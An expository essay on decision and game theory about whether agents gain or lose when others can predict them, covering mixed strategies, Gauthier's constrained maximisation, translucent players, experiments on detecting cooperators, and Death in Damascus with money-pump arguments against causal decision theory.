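# Whether Rational Agents Should Make Themselves Hard to Model, and What It Costs

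## What it means for others to model you

To model an agent is to predict what it will do from its record, its motives, its decision rule or, if it is a computer program, its code. For example, a bank tries to predict whether a borrower will repay, a goalkeeper tries to predict which way a striker will shoot, and a government tries to predict whether its ally will honour a treaty. Decision theory and game theory both deal with what follows from such predictions. Decision theory covers what a single agent has reason to choose, and game theory covers choices whose results depend on what other agents choose.

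An honest borrower benefits when a bank can predict his behavior accurately, but a striker taking a penalty is worse off when the goalkeeper can. An agent with some control over how much others can learn about it must therefore first decide whether to limit what they can predict, given what it would lose by doing so.

The prediction can be quite crude. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor as someone who predicts from a representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, a page of notes, or a computer simulation. Errors in the representation weaken the link between prediction and act but don't remove it. An agent is *readable*, or transparent, if others can predict its choices or its decision rule correctly. It is *translucent* if they can predict it better than chance but with errors, and *opaque* if they can learn nothing about it beyond what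 holds for agents in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), human beings are at least translucent, and firms and countries may be easier to read because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

### The pieces of a game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces *games* by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Kicking the rock takes some knowledge of its weight and the slope, but kicking the person also takes concealment, because a person who sees the kick coming will step aside. A game is a situation in which an agent can do its best only by anticipating how others will respond. The agents are called players, and a *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A *strategy* is a complete plan for how a player will respond to anything the others might do.

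The same entry describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while a hunter waits with a gun at one of them. The first bridge is otherwise safe. Falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. The hunter can work out any reason the fugitive finds for preferring a bridge, so she will wait at that bridge.

A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the best result, given what the others do. If the hunter knows that the fugitive will cross the rocky bridge, her best response is to wait there. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Everybody driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everybody driving on the left.

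The bridge game has no equilibrium in *pure* strategies, which leave nothing to chance, because one of the two players would always want to switch. It does have one in *mixed* strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The fugitive's probabilities must give the hunter no reason to favour any bridge. They do so when the fugitive's chance of choosing a bridge, multiplied by his chance of surviving any rocks or snakes on it, is the same for all three. He therefore takes the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocks with 40/121 and the cobras with 45/121, or about 30, 33 and 37 percent. He chooses the cobra bridge most often even though it is the most dangerous, and he survives about 60 percent of the time.

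A threat is *credible* if carrying it out would serve the threatener when the time came. Suppose a shop threatens a price war against any newcomer, but would make a profit of 3 by fighting and 6 by sharing the market. A newcomer that models the shop from these payoffs can ignore the threat and enter, expecting to share the market.

### Four things an observer can learn

A hunter who knows that the fugitive takes the cobra bridge 37 percent of the time still does not know which bridge he will take next. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) formalises the difference between knowing a player's probabilities and knowing their action. In its set-up, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to simulate it first by running or analysing a copy. One kind of simulation gives her the robot's *action*, including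 the result of any coin it tosses internally. The other gives her only its *mixed strategy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and it draws each move with probability one third. Alice wins every round if she can foresee the draw, but knowing only the probabilities doesn't help her. Now suppose Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that only plays rock, one that only plays paper and one that only plays scissors. If Alice can examine the robot he sends, the weaker kind of simulation, which gives her only the probabilities, is as good as the stronger kind, which predicts the draw, because "rock with probability 1" reveals the move. Bob randomises just as thoroughly in both versions, but in the second his draw takes place before Alice looks.

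An observer may instead learn the agent's *type*, meaning the facts about it that others may be unsure of. These are chiefly its payoffs or its disposition, which is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The hunter knows the fugitive's type, because he knows the fugitive wants to live. Conversely, customers may be sure that a shop will refund them without knowing whether its owner is honest or merely afraid of bad reviews.

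The most that others can learn about an agent is its whole *decision rule*, which fixes what it would do in every situation, including those that never arise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this with players who submit programs to act for them. Under full transparency, each program receives the other program as input. Under no transparency, it receives the same input whatever the other program is. Under partial transparency, it receives a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted.

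Seeing what an agent does reveals less than knowing the rule it follows. One program may cooperate with everybody, while another cooperates only with partners it can prove will cooperate. Both cooperate with a reliable partner, so watching them do so doesn't reveal which of them can be exploited, though only the first can.

Hiding one of the four, then, need not hide the others. An agent can publish its decision rule and keep its action secret, provided that the rule draws on random numbers nobody else can see. Keeping the rule secret, on the other hand, achieves little where the payoffs already dictate the choice. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. The row player's payoff comes first:

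| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **Defect** | T, S | P, P |

The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for joint cooperation, P the punishment for joint defection and S the sucker's payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares use $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. Defecting yields T instead of R if the other player cooperates, and P instead of S if the other player defects, so it is better either way. Joint defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer joint cooperation. Anyone who knows these payoffs, and knows that a player reasons this way, can predict the player's move without reading its code.

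### The hitchhiker and the pennies

Decision theorists have turned the philosopher Derek Parfit's story about a traveller stranded in a desert into a standard problem. In the version on GreaterWrong's wiki page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a man is about to die of thirst when a driver pulls up. The driver, who is entirely selfish and extremely good at reading faces, offers him a lift to town in return for $100 from a cash machine on arrival.

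By the time the man reaches the cash machine, he has already been saved, so paying the driver $100 gains him nothing. But the driver can tell in the desert whether the man will reason this way in town and refuse to pay, and leaves him there if so. If we value the man's life at $1,000,000, he ends up with $999,900 if he is someone who will pay and nothing if he isn't.

There is a long dispute over whether it is rational for him to pay once he is in town. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it brings about, so on this theory he should keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against causal decision theory and defend a rival theory on which he pays. The dispute is over which act to call rational, and its outcome doesn't change the payoffs. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, classify the story as a variant of the trust game,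 in which one player decides whether to rely on another who could profit from betrayal.

*Matching pennies* has no such room for mutual benefit. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, Even takes both, and otherwise Odd does. Even's payoff comes first:

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

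If Even can foresee Odd's choice, Odd loses a penny every round. If Odd tosses a fair coin and Even cannot foresee the result, Odd breaks even on average whatever Even does. Now suppose Odd's coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and Even learns this figure but not the individual tosses. Even can win six rounds in ten by always playing heads, for an average gain of a fifth of a penny per round.

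### The value of being modelled

The *value of being modelled* is the agent's payoff when others read it minus its payoff when they do not:

V = u(read) − u(not read)

The comparison holds the agent's disposition fixed and changes only what the other player knows.

In the hitchhiker's case, a driver who cannot read faces still has to decide whether to stop, and can go only by how often travellers in general pay. If the trip costs the driver $50 in fuel and time, and a share *p* of travellers pay $100, a lift brings in 100*p* − 50 dollars on average, so the driver will stop only if more than half of travellers pay. We call the driver wary if *p* is below one half and trusting if it is above.

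| Case | Read | Not read | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker who would pay, wary driver | 999,900 | 0 | +999,900 |
| Hitchhiker who would not pay, wary driver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hitchhiker who would pay, trusting driver | 999,900 | 999,900 | 0 |
| Hitchhiker who would not pay, trusting driver | 0 | 1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Odd with a fair coin, Even foresees the toss | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Odd with a fair coin, Even knows only the odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

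Readability saves the man in the first row and costs Odd a penny in the fifth, so the sign of V differs between the two games. The sign also varies within the hitchhiker's story, because being readable helps a man only if the driver would welcome what he found in him and would otherwise have expected worse. In matching pennies, the effect depends on which of the four objects Even gets.

The prisoner's dilemma adds a further condition, that a prediction is worth something to the person it concerns only if the other side acts on it. A player who always cooperates with a partner who always defects gets S whether or not the partner has read him, so V is zero. If the partner instead cooperates with exactly those players it predicts will cooperate, and defects otherwise, the same readable cooperator gets R.

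The sign of V depends only partly on how much the players' interests conflict. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, giving one player the ability to simulate the other never leaves the simulated player better off in equilibrium. But common interests do not guarantee a positive V. Kovařík and his colleagues also describe a profitable business partnership that collapses, to the loss of both partners, once one of them can easily predict the other's password.

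Computer scientists have defined a similar subtraction. Applicants who know how a lender scores them will adjust their figures to pass, but if the lender hides the rule, they still try to learn it and game what they have learned. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the prediction error of a hidden scoring rule minus that of a published one, where both are built to withstand gaming. They give a condition under which this price is strictly positive, so that the lender does better to publish. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), systems can choose how much to disclose, and full opacity is again not always in their interest. So an agent cannot assume that V is negative, even when its observers are trying to game it.

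### Two ways of limiting oneself

An agent that knows the sign of V can try to make modelling harder or easier. In the robot set-up, Bob may obfuscate the robot's design if Alice is his adversary. If he needs her trust, he may make the robot easier to understand, or even help to pay for her analysis. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of interpretable behaviour in artificial agents, notes more generally that an agent able to model its observer can use that ability to reveal or obscure its intentions.

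Both courses are limits that the agent places on itself, and both have drawbacks. An agent that makes itself *opaque* gives up whatever trust a correct prediction would have brought, and it can also end up acting worse than it otherwise would. If no one were hunting him, the fugitive would always cross by the safe bridge. He risks the cobras only to stay unpredictable.

*Simplifying* oneself to become readable has a different drawback. A traveller who always pays what he has promised follows a rule so simple that a driver may well see it in his face. But he also pays when an exception would have been justified, and every exception he allows himself gives the driver more to work out. In the desert, following the rule costs him $100. An agent that must deal with many different partners, and would like to treat each of them differently, can lose a good deal more by following a simple rule.

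An agent can follow a simple rule and still hide its next action. For example, a robot that picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability follows a very simple rule, but nobody without access to its random numbers can expect to beat it.

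## The argument for being readable

If the hitchhiker would pay, he gains from having a face that shows it. The philosopher David Gauthier based a general argument on such gains in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that an agent who cares only about its own payoff has reason to become one that keeps its agreements, because others will then be willing to make agreements with it.

Gauthier argued against the Fool in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who grants that people make covenants but thinks it reasonable to keep one only when doing so benefits him. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) explains that Hobbes did not trust people to keep their word, so he wanted a sovereign strong enough to make them. Gauthier wanted an answer that would work without enforcement. He argued that people who see through the Fool will refuse to deal with him, and that the Fool loses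 more by this than he gains by cheating.

The argument compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for him given what the others do, so he always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* in the same dilemma cooperates with partners she expects to cooperate and defects on everybody else. Uzan-Milofsky stresses that the constrained maximiser doesn't cooperate in order to benefit from people's trust later. She would cooperate with a stranger she will never meet again if she were confident enough that he would cooperate too.

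She also turns down bad bargains. Gauthier distinguishes between people who will join any scheme that leaves them better off than no scheme and people who will join only schemes that are nearly fair and efficient. If two partners could make $100 together and one would visibly settle for $1, the other has no reason to offer her much more. Gauthier therefore makes refusing unfair terms part of the disposition, and others have to be able to read this part too.

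### When everyone can see

The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma can be put on a scale from 0 to 1, where defecting on a cooperator yields 1 and cooperating with a defector yields 0. Joint cooperation yields u'' and joint defection yields a smaller payoff, u'. The share of constrained maximisers in the population is r.

It is easy to argue that a straightforward maximiser must do better than a constrained maximiser. When he meets a constrained maximiser, he gets 1, while she would get u''. When either meets a straightforward maximiser, the payoff is u'. If the probability of meeting a constrained maximiser is r, he averages r + (1 − r)u', and she averages only ru'' + (1 − r)u'.

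Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's reply. In the calculation, constrained maximisers cooperate with a man who always defects, but they would do that only if they didn't know his disposition. If everyone's disposition is plain to see, they defect on him, and he gets u' from everybody. A constrained maximiser still gets u'' from others of her kind, so her average is higher than his whenever there are any of them to meet.

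With u'' = 2/3, u' = 1/3 and an evenly divided population, a constrained maximiser averages 1/2 and a straightforward maximiser averages 1/3. A straightforward maximiser whom everybody mistook for a constrained one would average 2/3. Most of the argument's problems come from that last figure.

### When people can only half see

Gauthier had first published the argument in the 1970s. Derek Parfit noticed that this version implicitly assumed people were transparent, so in the book Gauthier supposed they were only translucent, meaning that others sometimes misread them. This required two more probabilities. The first, p, is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. The second, q, is the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one recognises her without being recognised, and so exploits her.

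Everybody can count on u', the payoff from joint defection, as a starting point. A constrained maximiser meets one of her own kind with probability r, and with probability p the two of them cooperate, which adds u'' − u'. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and with probability q he exploits her, which costs her the whole of u'. Her expected payoff is

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

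A straightforward maximiser gains only when he exploits somebody. This happens with probability rq and adds 1 − u', so he expects

u' + rq(1 − u')

Setting her payoff above his and dividing through by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition. Constraint pays if and only if

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what cooperators gain. The second reflects what a constrained maximiser loses to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. With u'' = 2/3, u' = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so cooperation between constrained maximisers must be more than three times as likely as exploitation.

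Gauthier leaves p and q open. To see how they depend on opacity, suppose that every player reads a partner correctly with the same probability s, and that one player's mistakes are independent of another's. Two constrained maximisers then recognise each other with probability s². A straightforward maximiser reads his victim correctly while she misreads him with probability s(1 − s). The ratio p/q is therefore s/(1 − s), and we can turn Gauthier's threshold into the accuracy that people would need. For the same payoffs:

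| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

In the evenly divided population, the case for constraint fails well before people become fully opaque. When readers are right 90 percent of the time, constraint is clearly worthwhile, since constrained agents average 0.45 and unconstrained agents average 0.36. At 75 percent, both average 0.40. At 60 percent, unconstrained agents are ahead, by 0.41 to 0.35. At 50 percent, everybody is guessing and p/q falls to 1, which cannot be enough in any population or for any payoffs, because cheating a cooperator always gains more than cooperating with one.

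### Objections to the argument

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument into two steps. It is rational to acquire the disposition, because people who have it do better, and once an agent has acquired it, it is rational to act as it directs. Critics have attacked the second step hardest. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, denies that a disposition is rational just because having it pays. He gives the analogy of a man who is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever gain it. The man would be better off without the desire, but Sobel thinks it may still be perfectly rational, since wealth is worth wanting for what it makes possible.

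Gauthier replies that a fully rational agent can examine and change how it deliberates. If maximising act by act leaves the agent worse off than another way of choosing would, it has a reason, by its own standard, to switch.

MacIntosh also objects that even if it pays to become a constrained maximiser before meeting a partner, it seems to pay to change back as soon as the partner has committed himself to cooperating. In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, Dean (1997) finds this perverse, because if a policy is the best one for a certain situation, the arrival of that situation can't make it wrong. He adds that constraint gives strange advice only when one person has misread the other, whereas straightforward maximisation leads even two people who read each other perfectly into joint defection.

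As with the hitchhiker, the payoffs don't depend on which act philosophers call rational, but MacIntosh's objection has practical force. An agent who would change back at the last moment is a straightforward maximiser with good intentions, and anyone who reads him well will treat him as one. To get the benefit, he must be *able* to forgo the last-minute gain. Gauthier's calculation gives him a motive to acquire that ability but doesn't show that he can.

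Another objection is that Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed. Sobel asks what happens if they aren't fixed, and Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, concludes that Gauthier's argument applies only to a single reasoner who enters a population of simple rule-followers. Franssen finds that when two rational players face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

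Gauthier's own formula shows part of the difficulty. In a population made up almost entirely of straightforward maximisers, r is close to zero, and a lone constrained maximiser expects u' − qu'. This is less than u' if there is any chance of her being taken in, so nobody there has a reason to become a constrained maximiser first. In a population of constrained maximisers who are good at reading each other, nobody has a reason to start cheating. Which of these states a society ends up in depends on its starting point, and individual calculation of Gauthier's kind won't move it from one to the other.

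The argument also works only if people can exclude a cheat once they have spotted him. This is simple in a two-player game, but Uzan-Milofsky points out that it often isn't elsewhere. An athlete who suspects one rival of taking steroids cannot take them against that rival alone and race clean against everyone else. It is also not obvious how to keep a tax evader from using a road or a lighthouse, and paying to exclude him would reduce the gains from cooperating.

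Gauthier held that an arrangement which fails to exclude straightforward maximisers will collapse. Sobel gives a counterexample to this claim, but it supports Gauthier's conclusion. Row, Column and Level are in a three-person prisoner's dilemma. Level always defects. Row and Column are constrained maximisers, and they still cooperate, because each gets 3 by doing so and would get 2 if all three defected. If Row became a straightforward maximiser, Column would get only 1 by cooperating alone, so Column would defect too and Row would drop to 2. Row therefore does better as a constrained maximiser because Column is watching him, even though Level free rides throughout.

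The hardest objection to answer is that Gauthier assumes the readability his argument depends on. The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that Gauthier takes for granted both that people can bind themselves in advance and that others can tell when they have. Uzan-Milofsky similarly complains that Gauthier explains in detail how a skill at spotting dispositions would make constraint rational, but says little about whether people have that skill.

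If other people can't detect whether an agent is constrained, the agent does best by seeming constrained while remaining free to defect. In the worked example, this yields 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the honest cooperator. Gauthier answered that people should get better at detection. According to Esmaeili, he concedes that constraint can look irrational to someone who has neglected this skill, but says that neglecting it was irrational.

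But cheats can practise too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, a report of laboratory experiments, notes that defectors stand to gain the most in the prisoner's dilemma, so people might be expected to put more into learning to cheat than into learning to catch cheats. Dean, who defends Gauthier, accepts that straightforward maximisation could become the right policy if everyone became much less translucent. Gauthier stopped defending the details of his book in 1993, according to Uzan-Milofsky, and later decided that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong place to start.

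### Players who think their plans will show

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed a different model of readability in 2013. Game theorists normally treat players as opaque, meaning that if one player switches from his intended strategy to another, the other players keep theirs. Halpern and Pass's *translucent players* believe that others may detect a switch. A man who meant to cooperate and then decides to defect may look guilty, and his partner may notice in time to defect as well.

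Formally, each player has beliefs about what the others will do for each combination of the strategy he intends and the strategy he actually plays. His intended strategy is rational if he expects to do at least as well by sticking to it as by switching to any other, given what he believes the others will do in each case.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises his partner's by a larger amount, b. The player intends to cooperate and believes that his partner will do so with probability β. He also believes that if he switches to defecting, his partner will notice with probability α and defect too.

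If he cooperates, he pays c for certain and receives b with probability β, so he expects βb − c. If he switches, he saves the cost, but the chance that his partner cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β, so he expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, that is, when αβb ≥ c

When α is zero, the condition fails and ordinary game theory applies. If b is three times c and the player thinks his partner will cooperate two times in three, he should cooperate if he thinks the chance of detection is at least one half.

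In this model, unlike in Gauthier's argument, the partner detects a change of plan while there is still time to respond, so defecting has an ordinary bad consequence for the player who does it. He can therefore go on maximising act by act and still cooperate, which matters for Sobel's objection. He has no such reason to cooperate, however, once the partner has moved and can no longer respond, which is the case Hobbes's Fool had in mind. Only Gauthier's kind of constraint, if anything, could lead a player to cooperate there.

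The same reasoning extends to groups. In a *public goods game*, each of N players has a dollar and decides how much to put into a pot, and every dollar in the pot returns ρ dollars to each player, where ρ is less than 1. A player who keeps his dollar gains 1 − ρ directly. But each of the N − 1 others may notice and withhold theirs too, which costs him αβρ(N − 1) in expectation. So contributing pays when αβρ(N − 1) is at least 1 − ρ. If ρ is one half, αβ has to reach 1/2 in a group of three but only 1/10 in a group of eleven, because every extra member is another person who might notice. Capraro and Halpern report that people in experiments do contribute more in larger groups and when the return is higher.

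Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that most of these experiments are anonymous and run over computers, so nobody can notice a guilty face. They suggest that people still carry their beliefs about being seen through from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are arguably out of place. This fits experiments in which a picture of watching eyes made people more generous in public goods games and less likely to litter. Their suggestion also means that α is a belief, and a player may cooperate because of it even if nobody can read him.

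### How readable people are

The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) ran the classic experiment on whether people can spot a cooperator. They put strangers into groups of three to talk for half an hour. The participants knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each then chose in secret and predicted what the others had chosen. The 99 participants made 198 predictions and did better than chance.

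Prediction accuracy in these games has to be compared with chance. Most people cooperate, and most people predict cooperation, so even random guesses at those rates are usually right. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports a study in which participants who already knew each other predicted correctly 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance.

Sparks and colleagues therefore measured accuracy by an odds ratio: the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that he predicts it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means no skill. They ran three new studies with the same basic design as Frank's and got ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00, the lowest indistinguishable from guessing. They then pooled these with Frank's experiment and two earlier replications. The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95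 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. People can therefore predict a partner's choice better than chance even when the partner has every reason to mislead them, though the results vary a good deal from study to study. The analysis leaves out participants who openly promised to defect, whose choices everyone predicted correctly.

We can compare this result with Gauthier's threshold because Frank's payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and nothing are those of the worked example, rescaled. If people misread cooperators and defectors equally often, an odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60 percent. The threshold in the table above is 67 percent even where everybody is a constrained maximiser, and 75 percent where half are. The top of the confidence interval corresponds to only 65 percent. Sparks and colleagues also found that people predict cooperation too often, which exposes them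 to more exploitation for each success.

On these numbers, strangers who have talked for half an hour or less are not readable enough for Gauthier's argument to work. The comparison is rough because one choice in a laboratory game is weak evidence of a lasting disposition. People who have known each other for years may also do much better than strangers, but the evidence on acquaintances is thin and mixed. In one of the earlier replications, by Jeannette Brosig, the few participants who already knew each other predicted perfectly, while acquaintances in Sparks's study did no better than chance.

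Readability also seems to depend on whether people know what decision they will face. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes, and only afterwards told them that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated in 66 percent of their decisions, but their conversation partners couldn't tell who would cooperate. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face, which an earlier experiment had linked to untrustworthiness, did not predict the players' decisions either.

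Manson and colleagues suggest that people who know about the game and can discuss it may be detecting lies about a stated intention, which is a different task from detecting a defector. If so, Frank's design is closer to Gauthier's theory, because Gauthier's agents make an agreement before they have a chance to break it. A person who has promised nothing may show fewer signs of what they intend to do.

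People nevertheless believe that others can see through them. Capraro and Halpern's 2016 version of *Translucent Players* cites experiments in which Gilovich and his colleagues found that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies, and that people think their disgust shows more than it does. The size of this error could matter a great deal. In Manson's game the benefit to the partner was twice the cost, so a player who expected the actual cooperation rate of 66 percent would have to believe the chance of detection, α, was at least 76 percent for cooperating to benefit him. If partners read others with 60 percent accuracy and cooperate with exactly those they trust, they cooperate with six in ten cooperators and four in ten defectors, which puts the real α at one third. A selfish player who cooperates for fear of discovery in such a game is making a mistake, and he would cooperate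 less if he learned how hard he is to read.

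## When being predicted costs you

A person who wants to be trusted gains when others read him correctly, but in a contest the same accuracy works against him. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, model a tennis serve as a contest of this kind. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and at the same moment the receiver leans one way or the other. In their example, the server's chances of winning the point are:

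| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

The game is zero-sum. If the server always aims left and the receiver knows it, the receiver leans left and the server wins 58 percent of points. If he always aims right, the receiver leans right and he wins 49 percent. If he instead aims at random, left eight times in fifteen on average, he wins 65 percent whichever way the receiver leans. He could announce these odds before the match and still win 65 percent.

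John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a solution like this. Each player picks the strategy that does best if the opponent finds it out and responds as harmfully as possible. Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* implies that, once players can randomise, the most the server can guarantee himself equals the least the receiver can hold him to. Here the receiver can hold him to 65 percent by leaning left two times in three, so the server gains nothing against a good receiver by keeping his odds secret.

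He does have to hide each draw. Suppose he turns his shoulders slightly before every serve to the left, and the receiver learns to spot it. Serving at random then wins him only about 54 percent of points, while serving left every time would win 58. Hiding the draw therefore wins him seven more points in a hundred than the best he could do without hiding it.

### The price of a coin

Suppose that Odd, in matching pennies, chooses for himself, and that Even predicts his choice with accuracy *a*. Odd then loses a penny with probability *a* and wins one with probability 1 − *a*, so his average loss per round is

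*a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1

If Odd used a fair coin that Even cannot predict, he would lose nothing on average, so the most he should pay to use it is also 2*a* − 1 per round. That is zero if Even is only guessing, half a penny if she is right 75 percent of the time, and a penny if she is always right. A coin is worth less if Even can predict its tosses with accuracy *b*. Odd still loses 2*b* − 1 per round when he uses it, so he should pay at most 2(*a* − *b*).

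Most people could benefit from choosing at random when an opponent is trying to predict them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's past moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost, which is about 62 percent of the rounds that weren't draws. If they had been betting a penny a round, its opponents should have been willing to pay nearly a quarter of a penny per round, draws aside, for a random number to choose their move.

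### Death in Damascus

Buying the coin is surprisingly hard to justify under causal decision theory. The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that they have an appointment the next day. Long ago, Death predicted whether the man would be in Damascus or Aleppo and wrote down that city. Death is very rarely wrong, but if the man is in the other city, he will live.

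Nothing the man does now can change where Death has arranged to meet him. But if he leans towards going to Aleppo, he has to expect Death there, which is a reason to stay in Damascus. Once he decides to stay, he has to expect Death in Damascus, which is a reason to leave.

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose the city. Death can foresee whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land. If Death's accuracy is *a*, the man survives with probability 1 − *a* when he chooses for himself and 1/2 when the coin chooses. If he values survival at 10 and death at 0, the coin toss is worth up to 10(*a* − 1/2) to him, or nearly 5 if Death is almost never wrong. This is five times the 2*a* − 1 from matching pennies, because the stakes are 5 instead of 1.

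Lu's *On Dicing with Death* goes through Ahmed's proof that a causal decision theorist will never prefer the coin. Let *d* be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. Riding to Aleppo is then worth 10*d*, staying is worth 10(1 − *d*), and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. The first two values add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Whatever the man believes about where Death is, and however accurate Death's predictions are, one of the cities therefore looks better than the coin by at least the fee.

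Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false. In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that Ahmed leaves out how the man's beliefs change as he deliberates. Each time he inclines towards a city, that city looks worse, so he ends up exactly undecided, and something in him other than reasoning has to break the tie. If Death cannot foresee how the tie will break, the man's choice is already as unpredictable as a coin toss, and he has no reason to pay the merchant for a coin.

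The hard case is when Death can foresee the tie-break but not the merchant's coin. Schwarz accepts that causal decision theory then leaves the man with no stable choice, and calls this a little awkward. But he thinks tossing the coin isn't obviously right either. Suppose the fee is both of the man's arms. If he is confident that he will toss the coin, he must think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he could ride straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. The weakness of this reply is that a man who reasons this way won't toss the coin, and Death will have taken that into account.

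Lu defends causal decision theory differently, by asking how Death could predict everything about a person's choice except the result of a coin toss. Lu thinks the story is incomplete without an explanation, and that the intuition in favour of the coin fades once someone supplies one. That may be right about Death, but it is less persuasive about a computer program, because someone who has the program's code can predict all of its choices but not a coin that somebody else tosses.

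### Taking money from a predictable buyer

The man in Damascus is in trouble whichever theory he follows, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer that a buyer could refuse. The buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1 or walk away. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer knows that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

Whichever $1 box the buyer chooses has a 25 percent chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents on average. But a causal decision theorist reasons that his choice cannot affect what is already in the boxes. He knows that at least one box contains money, because the seller can have predicted the purchase of at most one. His probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so he must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more. That box looks worth at least $1.50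 to him, so he buys it, though once he has paid he will agree with the seller that it is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The boxes will be offered on Tuesday, and on Monday the seller proposes to cancel that offer for 20 cents. The buyer can foresee that he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by turning down both the cancellation and the boxes.

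The LessWrong article *Death in Damascus* describes a similar trick with a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the man survives. While he is choosing a city, he thinks one of them gives him at least an even chance of surviving, so he buys the ticket. Once he has chosen, he expects to die and will sell it back for a cent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller only needs to predict the buyer slightly better than chance. This is their answer to defenders of causal decision theory who might object that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will still think that one of them is worth at least $1.05, but the one he buys will be worth 94.5 cents on average. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

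The buyer would do much better if he chose between the boxes by tossing a coin. If the seller had filled one box and couldn't foresee the toss, he would find $3 half the time and make 50 cents on average. However, causal decision theory never gives him a positive reason to toss, because he will consider it only if the two boxes look equally good. If the seller can see him take out a coin, she can also punish him by emptying both boxes. Tossing then makes him worse off even by his own reckoning, so he goes back to choosing for himself.

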